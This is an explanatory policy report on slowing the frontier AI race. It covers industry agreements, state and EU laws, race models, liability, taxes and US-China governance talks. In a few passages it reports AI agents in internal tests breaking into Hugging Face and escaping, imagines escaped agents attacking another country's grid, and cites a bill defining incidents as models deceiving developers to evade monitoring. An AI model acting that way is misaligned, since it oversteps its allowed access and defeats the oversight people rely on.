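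The safer route is an exemption, which other industries have received for matters of public importance. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants companies to start setting standards before any law passes, but he concedes that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. So even companies willing to slow down together may need the government's permission. Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's essay appeared, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

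The law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself, publishing its test results, or letting in more evaluators, so it does not excuse a company that fails to do these things.

### Companies that stay outside

Meta's public position shows how far the companies are from agreeing on speed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" and said that its controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he made the same point about public confidence at the White House. These statements support checking models, but a company can check its models thoroughly while developing them as fast as it can.

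Companies that voiced support for pacing have not released fewer models, either. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September essay, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and two more models in November before it paused the general release of new frontier models. No company had promised to release fewer models, though.

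The longer an agreement lasts, the more time developers outside it have to catch up. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans all halved their speed, a Chinese developer that was twelve months behind and continued at full speed would catch up in two years, or in one year if the Americans stopped completely. Catching up could take longer if the Chinese developer lacked chips or depended on copying the leaders, but no agreement among American companies can remove the problem.

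The members could invite a newcomer to join, but by then it would have the leverage to demand favourable terms. A slower frontier also gives more companies time to reach it, so more parties may have to agree.

### Do the leaders want to freeze their lead?

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because they are winning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition pushes AI companies towards dangerous choices, but notes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell its shares. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks rules aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" would let the incumbents write them and keep everyone else out. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times similarly accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

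These critics can cite Amodei himself, who wrote that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety without giving up developers' commercial advantage or America's lead. Caution also hasn't obviously hurt Anthropic much so far. Its shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the training delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

The reply is that a company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs. No company can remove the competitive pressure by holding back alone, but a common rule could ease it for all of them. If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is right, preserving a company's lead also has some public value, because a leader with a close rival has less room to be careful.

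How much a rule favours the leaders depends on how it works. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the most advanced developer would usually be the first to fail a test, and companies with less capable models could use the pause to catch up. A ban on training anything larger than today's models would instead preserve the current ranking. Expensive paperwork would hurt small companies most, unless the rule exempted them until they came near the frontier.

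Karpf's objection is mainly about who decides, and the promises of 2026 do little to address it. The companies wrote their own safety rules, will meet to set the common standards, and choose the evaluators who check their work. An auditor that the companies could not choose or dismiss would address the objection better, but they would have to give up more control than any of them has offered so far.

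## Why do governments hesitate to require caution, and how could they make it pay?

Companies are reluctant to give an auditor real power over them, but a government can appoint one without their consent. It can also fine a company that races and order every rival in its territory to slow down at the same time, which also solves the problem with competition law. Few governments have gone that far. As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring frontier developers to take precautions, and the states that had laws mostly asked developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents.

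### What governments fear losing

The costs of a safety rule are easier to see than its benefits, which are accidents that never happen. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The CCIA chose the assumptions behind this estimate, but a legislator can still quote it in a debate, and nobody can offer a comparable figure for a catastrophe that a rule prevented.

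Governments also fear that companies will leave. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, argues that differing state rules cost small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. But moving its head office wouldn't help a frontier developer, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models people in the state can use (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). To escape these laws, a company would have to give up its customers in those states. It could still build its data centres elsewhere, but many voters would welcome that, since they passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November.

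Lobbying has had a clearer effect. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it after strong opposition from industry. Legislators in New York and California then added compulsory outside testing or auditing to bills, but removed it before the governors signed them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes the opposition to the New York provision as fierce. It finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while the ones that became law resemble what the companies already do.

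Lack of expertise is a better reason to hesitate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic at first supported only disclosure rules because nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Anthropic had found with its own safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can use up nearly all of a company's compliance effort on things that turn out to matter little, and still omit some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a list much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. By June 2026, however, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules.

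In Washington, the strongest fear is of falling behind China. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes this fear as central to the Trump administration's turn against regulation. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Someone who believes this will see a domestic safety rule as choosing caution in a prisoner's dilemma while the rival races ahead.

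### What the states require

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
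| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 (audits from January 2028) | The same as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

According to CSIS, the reporting deadline is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California and Illinois, shortened to 24 hours in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

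These penalties are tiny for the companies. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3 million every 40 minutes. A fine may still embarrass a company, but no company would delay an important model for a week to avoid one.

The Illinois audit is the most demanding duty in the table. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has anything like it. But the audit checks compliance, so a developer that promises little in its safety framework leaves the auditor little to check. None of the three laws lets an official stop a release because a model is too dangerous.

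Illinois also needs auditors who understand frontier models, and few exist. Two other California bills proposed ways to build up the profession. SB 813 would use state-approved private bodies, and AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told its officials to study a system of independent verification organisations.

The compute threshold may also miss some important models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Developers rarely publish these figures, so the true count was probably higher, and the threshold is hard to enforce against a company that disputes an outside estimate.

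### What the European Union requires

The European Union has become more lenient about ordinary uses of AI while gaining power over the most capable models. Its AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Some of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards weren't ready and partly to reduce costs for business.

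The delay doesn't apply to the separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of these models, fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest penalty in Illinois.

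The EU also covers more models. Its strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and CSIS notes that the EU's AI Office can add smaller models it considers a systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluation, but lets a company skip it if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator.

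A European order to withdraw a model would protect customers in Europe, and losing that market could hurt the company that developed it. But the order wouldn't stop the company from training the model in the United States, using it there for its own research, or losing control of it.

### The federal government against the states

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI but has not put strong federal rules in place of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

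An executive order can't cancel a state law, but a lawsuit can still pressure a state into changing it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote its AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued and before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC says the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

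The administration became more interested in safety after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos because the model could find thousands of software flaws by itself. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested that such models should first be "proven safe". Trump's June order made the review voluntary. Yet that same month the government moved quickly to bar people who weren't US citizens from Mythos and Fable, using its export rules, because it was worried about who would use them.

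The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports. Under the text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), serious incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

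In exchange, the original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier draft with a three-year ban, and Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If Congress blocks stronger state laws and then passes a weak federal one, developers could have fewer duties than before.

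The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Trahan released an outline under which state laws stricter than the federal one would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes and that she may go ahead without him. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes.

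### Would fewer companies be safer?

All these laws take the number of competitors as given. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, asked what happens when a government changes that number or the resources each firm has. In their model, several firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe, but slows the firm down and makes it less likely to finish first.

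If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the race gets faster and AGI, once built, is more likely to end in doom. A simplified contest shows why. In it, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. With one equal rival, a firm that works 1% faster raises its chance of winning by about 0.5% (from 50% to roughly 50.25%). With four equal rivals, the same 1% increase in speed raises its chance by about 0.8%. A monopolist gains nothing by working faster, because it is already certain to win.

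The number of firms also determines whether the race is worth winning. Below a critical number, each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, the firms have cut safety so far that achieving AGI has negative expected value even for the winner, but they keep racing. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, that doom costs every firm 100, and that any firm's AGI has a 60% chance of causing doom. These numbers are invented. The winner can expect

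0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20,

and a firm that lets a rival win can expect −60. Every firm would be best off if nobody built AGI, since each would then get 0. But a firm that expects somebody to build it would rather win. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reached a similar result for two developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that a crowded market can push firms into this position.

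Their most surprising result is that limiting computing power and other resources can make doom more likely. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. It also makes AGI more likely to end in doom when there are more firms than the critical number, but less likely when there are fewer, because firms then have room to pursue both speed and safety. A government that rationed chips among a few well-placed companies could therefore make each of them less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

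This advice would be hard to follow because the critical number depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much it is worth, and nobody can measure either. A government that guessed wrong would make the danger worse. Even if it guessed right, AGI would arrive sooner, and institutions would have less time to prepare. The model also considers only the risk of doom, not who ends up with power. A government that merged the frontier developers into two companies might slow the race but leave both companies too powerful to regulate.

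Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can sometimes benefit from binding themselves to slower, safer development, because their competitors respond by slowing down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals may speed up instead if the prize for winning is small enough.

### Power to block a release

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of frontier AI models. This would treat them like new types of aircraft, which must pass technical tests before the Federal Aviation Administration lets airlines fly them.

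This could make racing worse for a company than caution. Suppose a company that races against a cautious rival gets 4, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 1 if the government blocks its model. If the government blocks half of all rushed models, racing is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 the company would get from caution. Racing is worth less than caution whenever the chance of a block exceeds one in three.

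The rules in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review their risk reports and publish its opinion.

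A government agency could then act if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Fines would grow with the company's worldwide revenue, making them harder to ignore than those in Illinois.

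Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of this power. The agency could be required to go to court for each penalty, and it could be forbidden to act on its own opinion of the risk. These limits would make it harder for a president to punish an unfriendly company. But an agency official who noticed a danger that an evaluator had missed might have no power to act. A lot would depend on who picks the evaluator. Anthropic recognises that companies would look for a lenient one, and suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

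OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release and that most of the institutions the plan relies on do not exist yet.

The main weakness of a rule about releases is that it may apply too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests, so the break-in did not depend on a release. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on their riskiest internal models, but its penalties mostly concern deployment. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend development and internal use as well, but only in an emergency, when there might be no time to prove that the risk was imminent. Requiring a licence to begin a large training run would allow the government to intervene earlier,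 but there would not yet be a model to test.

A regulator also has to be willing to say no. Officials who think losing to China is the greater danger might never use the powers Anthropic proposes, even if they had all of them.

### Making developers pay for harm

Under strict liability, a developer has to compensate the people its AI harms, even if it took reasonable care. This tackles the externality directly, because the developer can no longer leave most of the cost to others.

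Liability can also undo the perverse result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the earlier example, where deployment costs 10 and goes safely 80% of the time, each developer rushes once the prize exceeds 12.5, though it can expect to gain only above 262.5. Now suppose that whoever deploys must also pay the public 1,000 in damages if it goes wrong. That adds an expected cost of 200, which a developer can avoid by not deploying. It will then rush only if

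0.8 × prize > 10 + 200,

which means a prize above 262.5. Developers would no longer rush to deploy an AI that they expected to lose from.

The main problem with liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer could pay only 200 before going bankrupt, its expected cost would be 40, and it would rush for any prize above 62.5. A catastrophe that killed most people would leave no court to award damages. So liability works best for serious harms that a company could pay for and survive, such as a large cyberattack. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents.

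Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay for damage, and would reward caution before any accident. If an insurer thought a careful developer had a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and a careless one had a 3% chance, it would charge the careful developer at least $100 million a year and the careless one at least $300 million. But OpenAI takes in the $200 million difference in about two days, so the discount wouldn't persuade it to delay a release for long. Insurance would need to cover much larger losses to change a release date. Insurers have almost no record of such losses to base prices on, and one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

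Liability and licensing can work together, as long as passing a test doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's framework says that passing should not give this protection. If a licence gave immunity, a developer that knew about a danger the evaluator had missed would have less reason to fix it.

### Taxing the race, or the prize

A tax on computing power would make speed more expensive. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so a tax of slightly more than 1 on racing would make caution the better choice for both.

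However, a tax on compute would fall on more than racing. As Gan explains, capability research, safety research and customer service all use the same chips. A company facing a higher bill might cut safety research first, because it brings in the least money. Taxing only capability research would give companies a reason to call their work safety research, and the two are often hard to tell apart. A tax that leaves a few firms with fewer resources could also raise the risk of doom, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

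The government could tax the winner's profits instead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a voluntary version, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. It builds on the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can sustain a safety level of 0.6 if each team values a rival's success at half its own, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If a tax takes a quarter of the winner's prize, undercutting a leader with safety level *s* pays only if

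0.75 × (*s* − 0.3) > 0.5 × *s*,

which means *s* must be above 0.9. The chance of disaster falls to 10%.

The tax works here because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. It does nothing if a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, because even a small prize is then worth any risk. Some developers may come close to that view if they care more about shaping the technology than about money, or if they think a rival would use it to dominate everyone else. A tax on one country's developers also doesn't reduce the prize for foreign rivals.

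### Paying for caution

A government could pay companies to be cautious instead of taxing them for racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a payment of slightly more than 1 for caution would work as well as the tax. But the government would have to pay both companies every time they were cautious, while a tax that prevented the race would cost it very little.

The money could also pay for work the company had already planned. If a developer planned to spend $1 billion on safety research and receives a $500 million grant, it can move half of its own money to capability research. Safety spending then stays the same and the race speeds up. Gan's labs likewise put more into capability research when a rule makes them spend more on safety.

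Grants to outside researchers avoid some of this problem, especially if the researchers publish what they find. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive to both firms. A single company has too little reason to pay for research that also helps its rivals, so public money can fill the gap. Anthropic also suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they don't depend on the companies they review. But these subsidies help most if companies already want to slow down, and do little to stop a company that would rather race.

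### A public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. It could make the race safer by winning or by leading private firms to be more cautious.

Private firms might stand aside for a safer public project, as the invented example with a 60% chance of doom illustrates. A firm that expects a reckless rival to win gets −60 by standing aside and −20 by winning. If its only competitor is a public project with a 10% chance of doom, it gets −10 by standing aside, so it would rather let the project win. This works less well when other reckless firms remain in the race, because standing aside might help one of them instead.

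A public project could also fail by joining the race. Its caution would depend on the government that ran it, and the pressure to beat another country might be stronger than the pressure to please investors. To have any influence at the frontier, it would need chips and staff on the scale of the leading companies, and Anthropic alone has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The Harris School says that Switzerland is advancing a similar model, but a small public project would be more useful for research than for winning a race. If a large one won, one government would control the technology. Amodei worries that very capable AI can't safely be left entirely to either companies or governments, and wants checks on both.

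### Do these rules protect the companies they are meant to control?

The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have long warned that AI regulation would protect the largest companies from new competitors. Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of the technology industry, has argued more generally that regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over the people who regulate it, is easier in industries with only a few large firms, because they can agree on what to ask a government for more easily than a hundred small ones can. By that reasoning, a government that followed Dziuda's advice to limit the number of developers would also make its regulators easier to capture.

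The revenue threshold answers part of this objection. Illinois doesn't require a start-up with no sales to pay for an audit, and the cost should be modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Even small companies have some lighter duties if they train a large enough model. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so legislators may need to raise the compute threshold if they want the laws to cover only frontier models.

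The history of these laws also suggests that large companies don't simply want more regulation. Industry fought SB 1047 and the compulsory audits in New York. Anthropic supported several of the state laws, but Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says firms may want common rules because they ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. That reason would apply to small companies in the race as well as large ones.

The lobbying supports a different version of the claim that companies have captured regulation. If the laws that pass require only what the big companies already do, those companies have kept the rules weak, whether or not they have kept competitors out. Exempting more start-ups wouldn't fix this. Larger fines and evaluators chosen by the government would help more, and would cost the biggest companies enough for them to notice.

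Critics who prefer openness to licensing can cite one of Gan's results. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead by racing, and all of them would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan doesn't think real publication would work that well, because it comes late, labs keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals can read the rest. Publishing findings about dangerous capabilities could also help people misuse them, a risk his model leaves out.

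## How much international governance of AI exists, and why is it weak?

A country's laws can restrain only the developers it has power over, and no institution has such power worldwide. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that this gap could be fatal to a civilisation that keeps inventing things. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly through luck, because we can't see a ball's colour before drawing it or put it back afterwards.

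### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

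- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

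Suppose anyone could build a bomb at home that would destroy a city. If one person in a million wanted to use it, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 of them. Ordinary policing would fail, because even police who stopped 99.9% of them would miss eight, each of whom could destroy a city. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but any plausible figure leads to the same problem.

A technology can also cause a catastrophe that nobody wants. Two states may each fear that the other will strike first, or millions of people may each do small harms that add up. Better policing wouldn't help, because the states themselves are the danger in the first case and the harmful acts may be legal in the second. A race between countries to build dangerous AI resembles the standoff between two states, while an open-weight model that helped people make weapons would resemble the homemade bomb.

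Bostrom also discusses inventions that prove more dangerous than their makers expected. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Competition makes such mistakes more likely if it leaves less time to check for them.

He considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives so that fewer people have dangerous ones, building extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He doubts that anyone could stop technological development in general, though slowing the dangerous parts and speeding up the protective ones might help. Changing motives would have to work on nearly everyone. That leaves policing to stop small groups and global governance to restrain reckless states. In his most extreme illustration of policing, everyone wears a device with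 cameras and microphones, and officials step in when software flags something suspicious.

One objection is that these remedies could lead to tyranny. A government that can stop every would-be bomb maker can also stop every dissident, and a world government would have no foreign rivals to shelter exiles or show its subjects a better life. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), arguing that a totalitarian world state could last far longer than earlier dictatorships. Bostrom concedes the danger. He argues that stronger governance could prevent some catastrophes and cause others, so the choice depends on how likely each is, but nobody has a good estimate of either.

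The objection has less force against controls on frontier AI than against Bostrom's surveillance of everyone. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could watch a few dozen data centres and leave ordinary people alone. This would change if dangerous models could be trained on hardware that anyone can buy. Even a body that controlled only the chips would have a great deal of power, which is a reason to limit how it may use that power. At the moment, though, the world has almost nothing like such a body and is far from having a tyrannical one.

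### What already exists

Several international bodies deal with AI, but none can order a frontier developer to stop.

| | Who takes part | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that choose to join | Requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from AI | States that ratify it, once enough have done so |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Summarises the evidence every year | Nobody |
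| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Holds a yearly discussion | Nobody |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Develops and tries out common tests | Nobody |
| AI summits | Governments, with companies as guests | Issues declarations and collects promises | Nobody |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, was the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU have signed the convention, but China has not. Signing alone doesn't create the treaty's full obligations. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it, and fewer than five had done so by the end of 2025.

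Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about racing. It doesn't cover national defence, it lets members exempt national security activities, and it leaves out most research on unreleased systems. A developer's internal training run could fall under all three exceptions. Members must report on what they have done, but no court can fine them for doing too little. They also have much freedom in how they deal with private companies.

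The UN's AI panel and Dialogue came out of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can't recommend policies or study military uses of AI. It can still be useful, because governments that disagree about the danger might trust a joint panel more than a rival's scientists or a company's own tests. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. These meetings give countries without an AI industry a place to speak but can't adopt rules.

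The safety institutes do more technical work. Their network began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. In joint exercises, members ran the same tests on the same models in several languages and compared results, which shows where a test's results depend on who runs it. Any future agreement would need tests that its members trust. But most of the institutes can examine a model only if its developer allows it, and China isn't in the network. In late 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and described its subject as measurement, evaluation and science.

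The international AI summits have drawn the widest attention. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following year, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, many more than had signed at Bletchley, but it was voluntary and mostly concerned access to AI and its benefits rather than catastrophic harm.

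The summits still produced two things of lasting use. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley meeting. The promise companies made in Seoul resembles later laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to publish a safety framework. A voluntary international promise can therefore make it easier to pass binding domestic laws, though these states might have passed theirs without it.

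### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, have dealt with each other on AI mainly in private. Their governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed under President Trump. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reported that in July 2026, after Trump mentioned possible discussions, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out the "important consensus" that Trump and Xi had reached on AI. Negotiators met the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that AI was among the topics.

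Trump then played down the prospects, saying on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports a different account from China, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

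The summit did produce an agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet with two main commitments. The U.S. and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and would meet again by November. They would also open a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The fact sheet left unclear what counts as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reports that China's government confirmed both commitments.

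If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company's network, China might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick explanation over a hotline could stop China from retaliating, but the American government would first have to know what had happened. After Hugging Face disclosed July's attack, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, and a hotline would have carried no useful warning until then. A hotline would work better if companies had to report escaped agents to their governments within hours.

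The channel also does nothing to slow development. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead shouldn't open up its technology to the other country. He estimated the American lead at a year or more. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a larger lead leaves room for more caution, but Trump treated the lead as a reason to keep going.

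Before the next summit, the United States described a somewhat larger agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the September talks, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be a real but modest step, since agreeing on how to measure a danger is easier than agreeing to give something up to reduce it. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

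Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Before their meeting, Trump told the other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Daily Sabah also reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before. Trump and Xi then talked for about an hour, with trade, Iran and Taiwan also on the agenda. According to China's account, quoted in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi said the two countries should strengthen their coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

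### Did they agree on guardrails?

Some reports, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), say the leaders had settled on minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, but Trump's own words support a weaker claim. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, quotes him on 20 November: "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." He gave no content, date or method of enforcement. The passages of China's account that reached the foreign press mention coordination and human control, but not a set of agreed minimum rules. So the two leaders seem to have agreed to work on guardrails, which is new for Trump, but they haven't shown that any exist.

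The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a more specific result. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. This covers more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

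The wording is vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by software is "involved", but may simply be accepting the software's recommendations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war unless the limits were clear. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. The rule also covers only the use of AI in war, so a developer could follow it and still lose control of a model in training.

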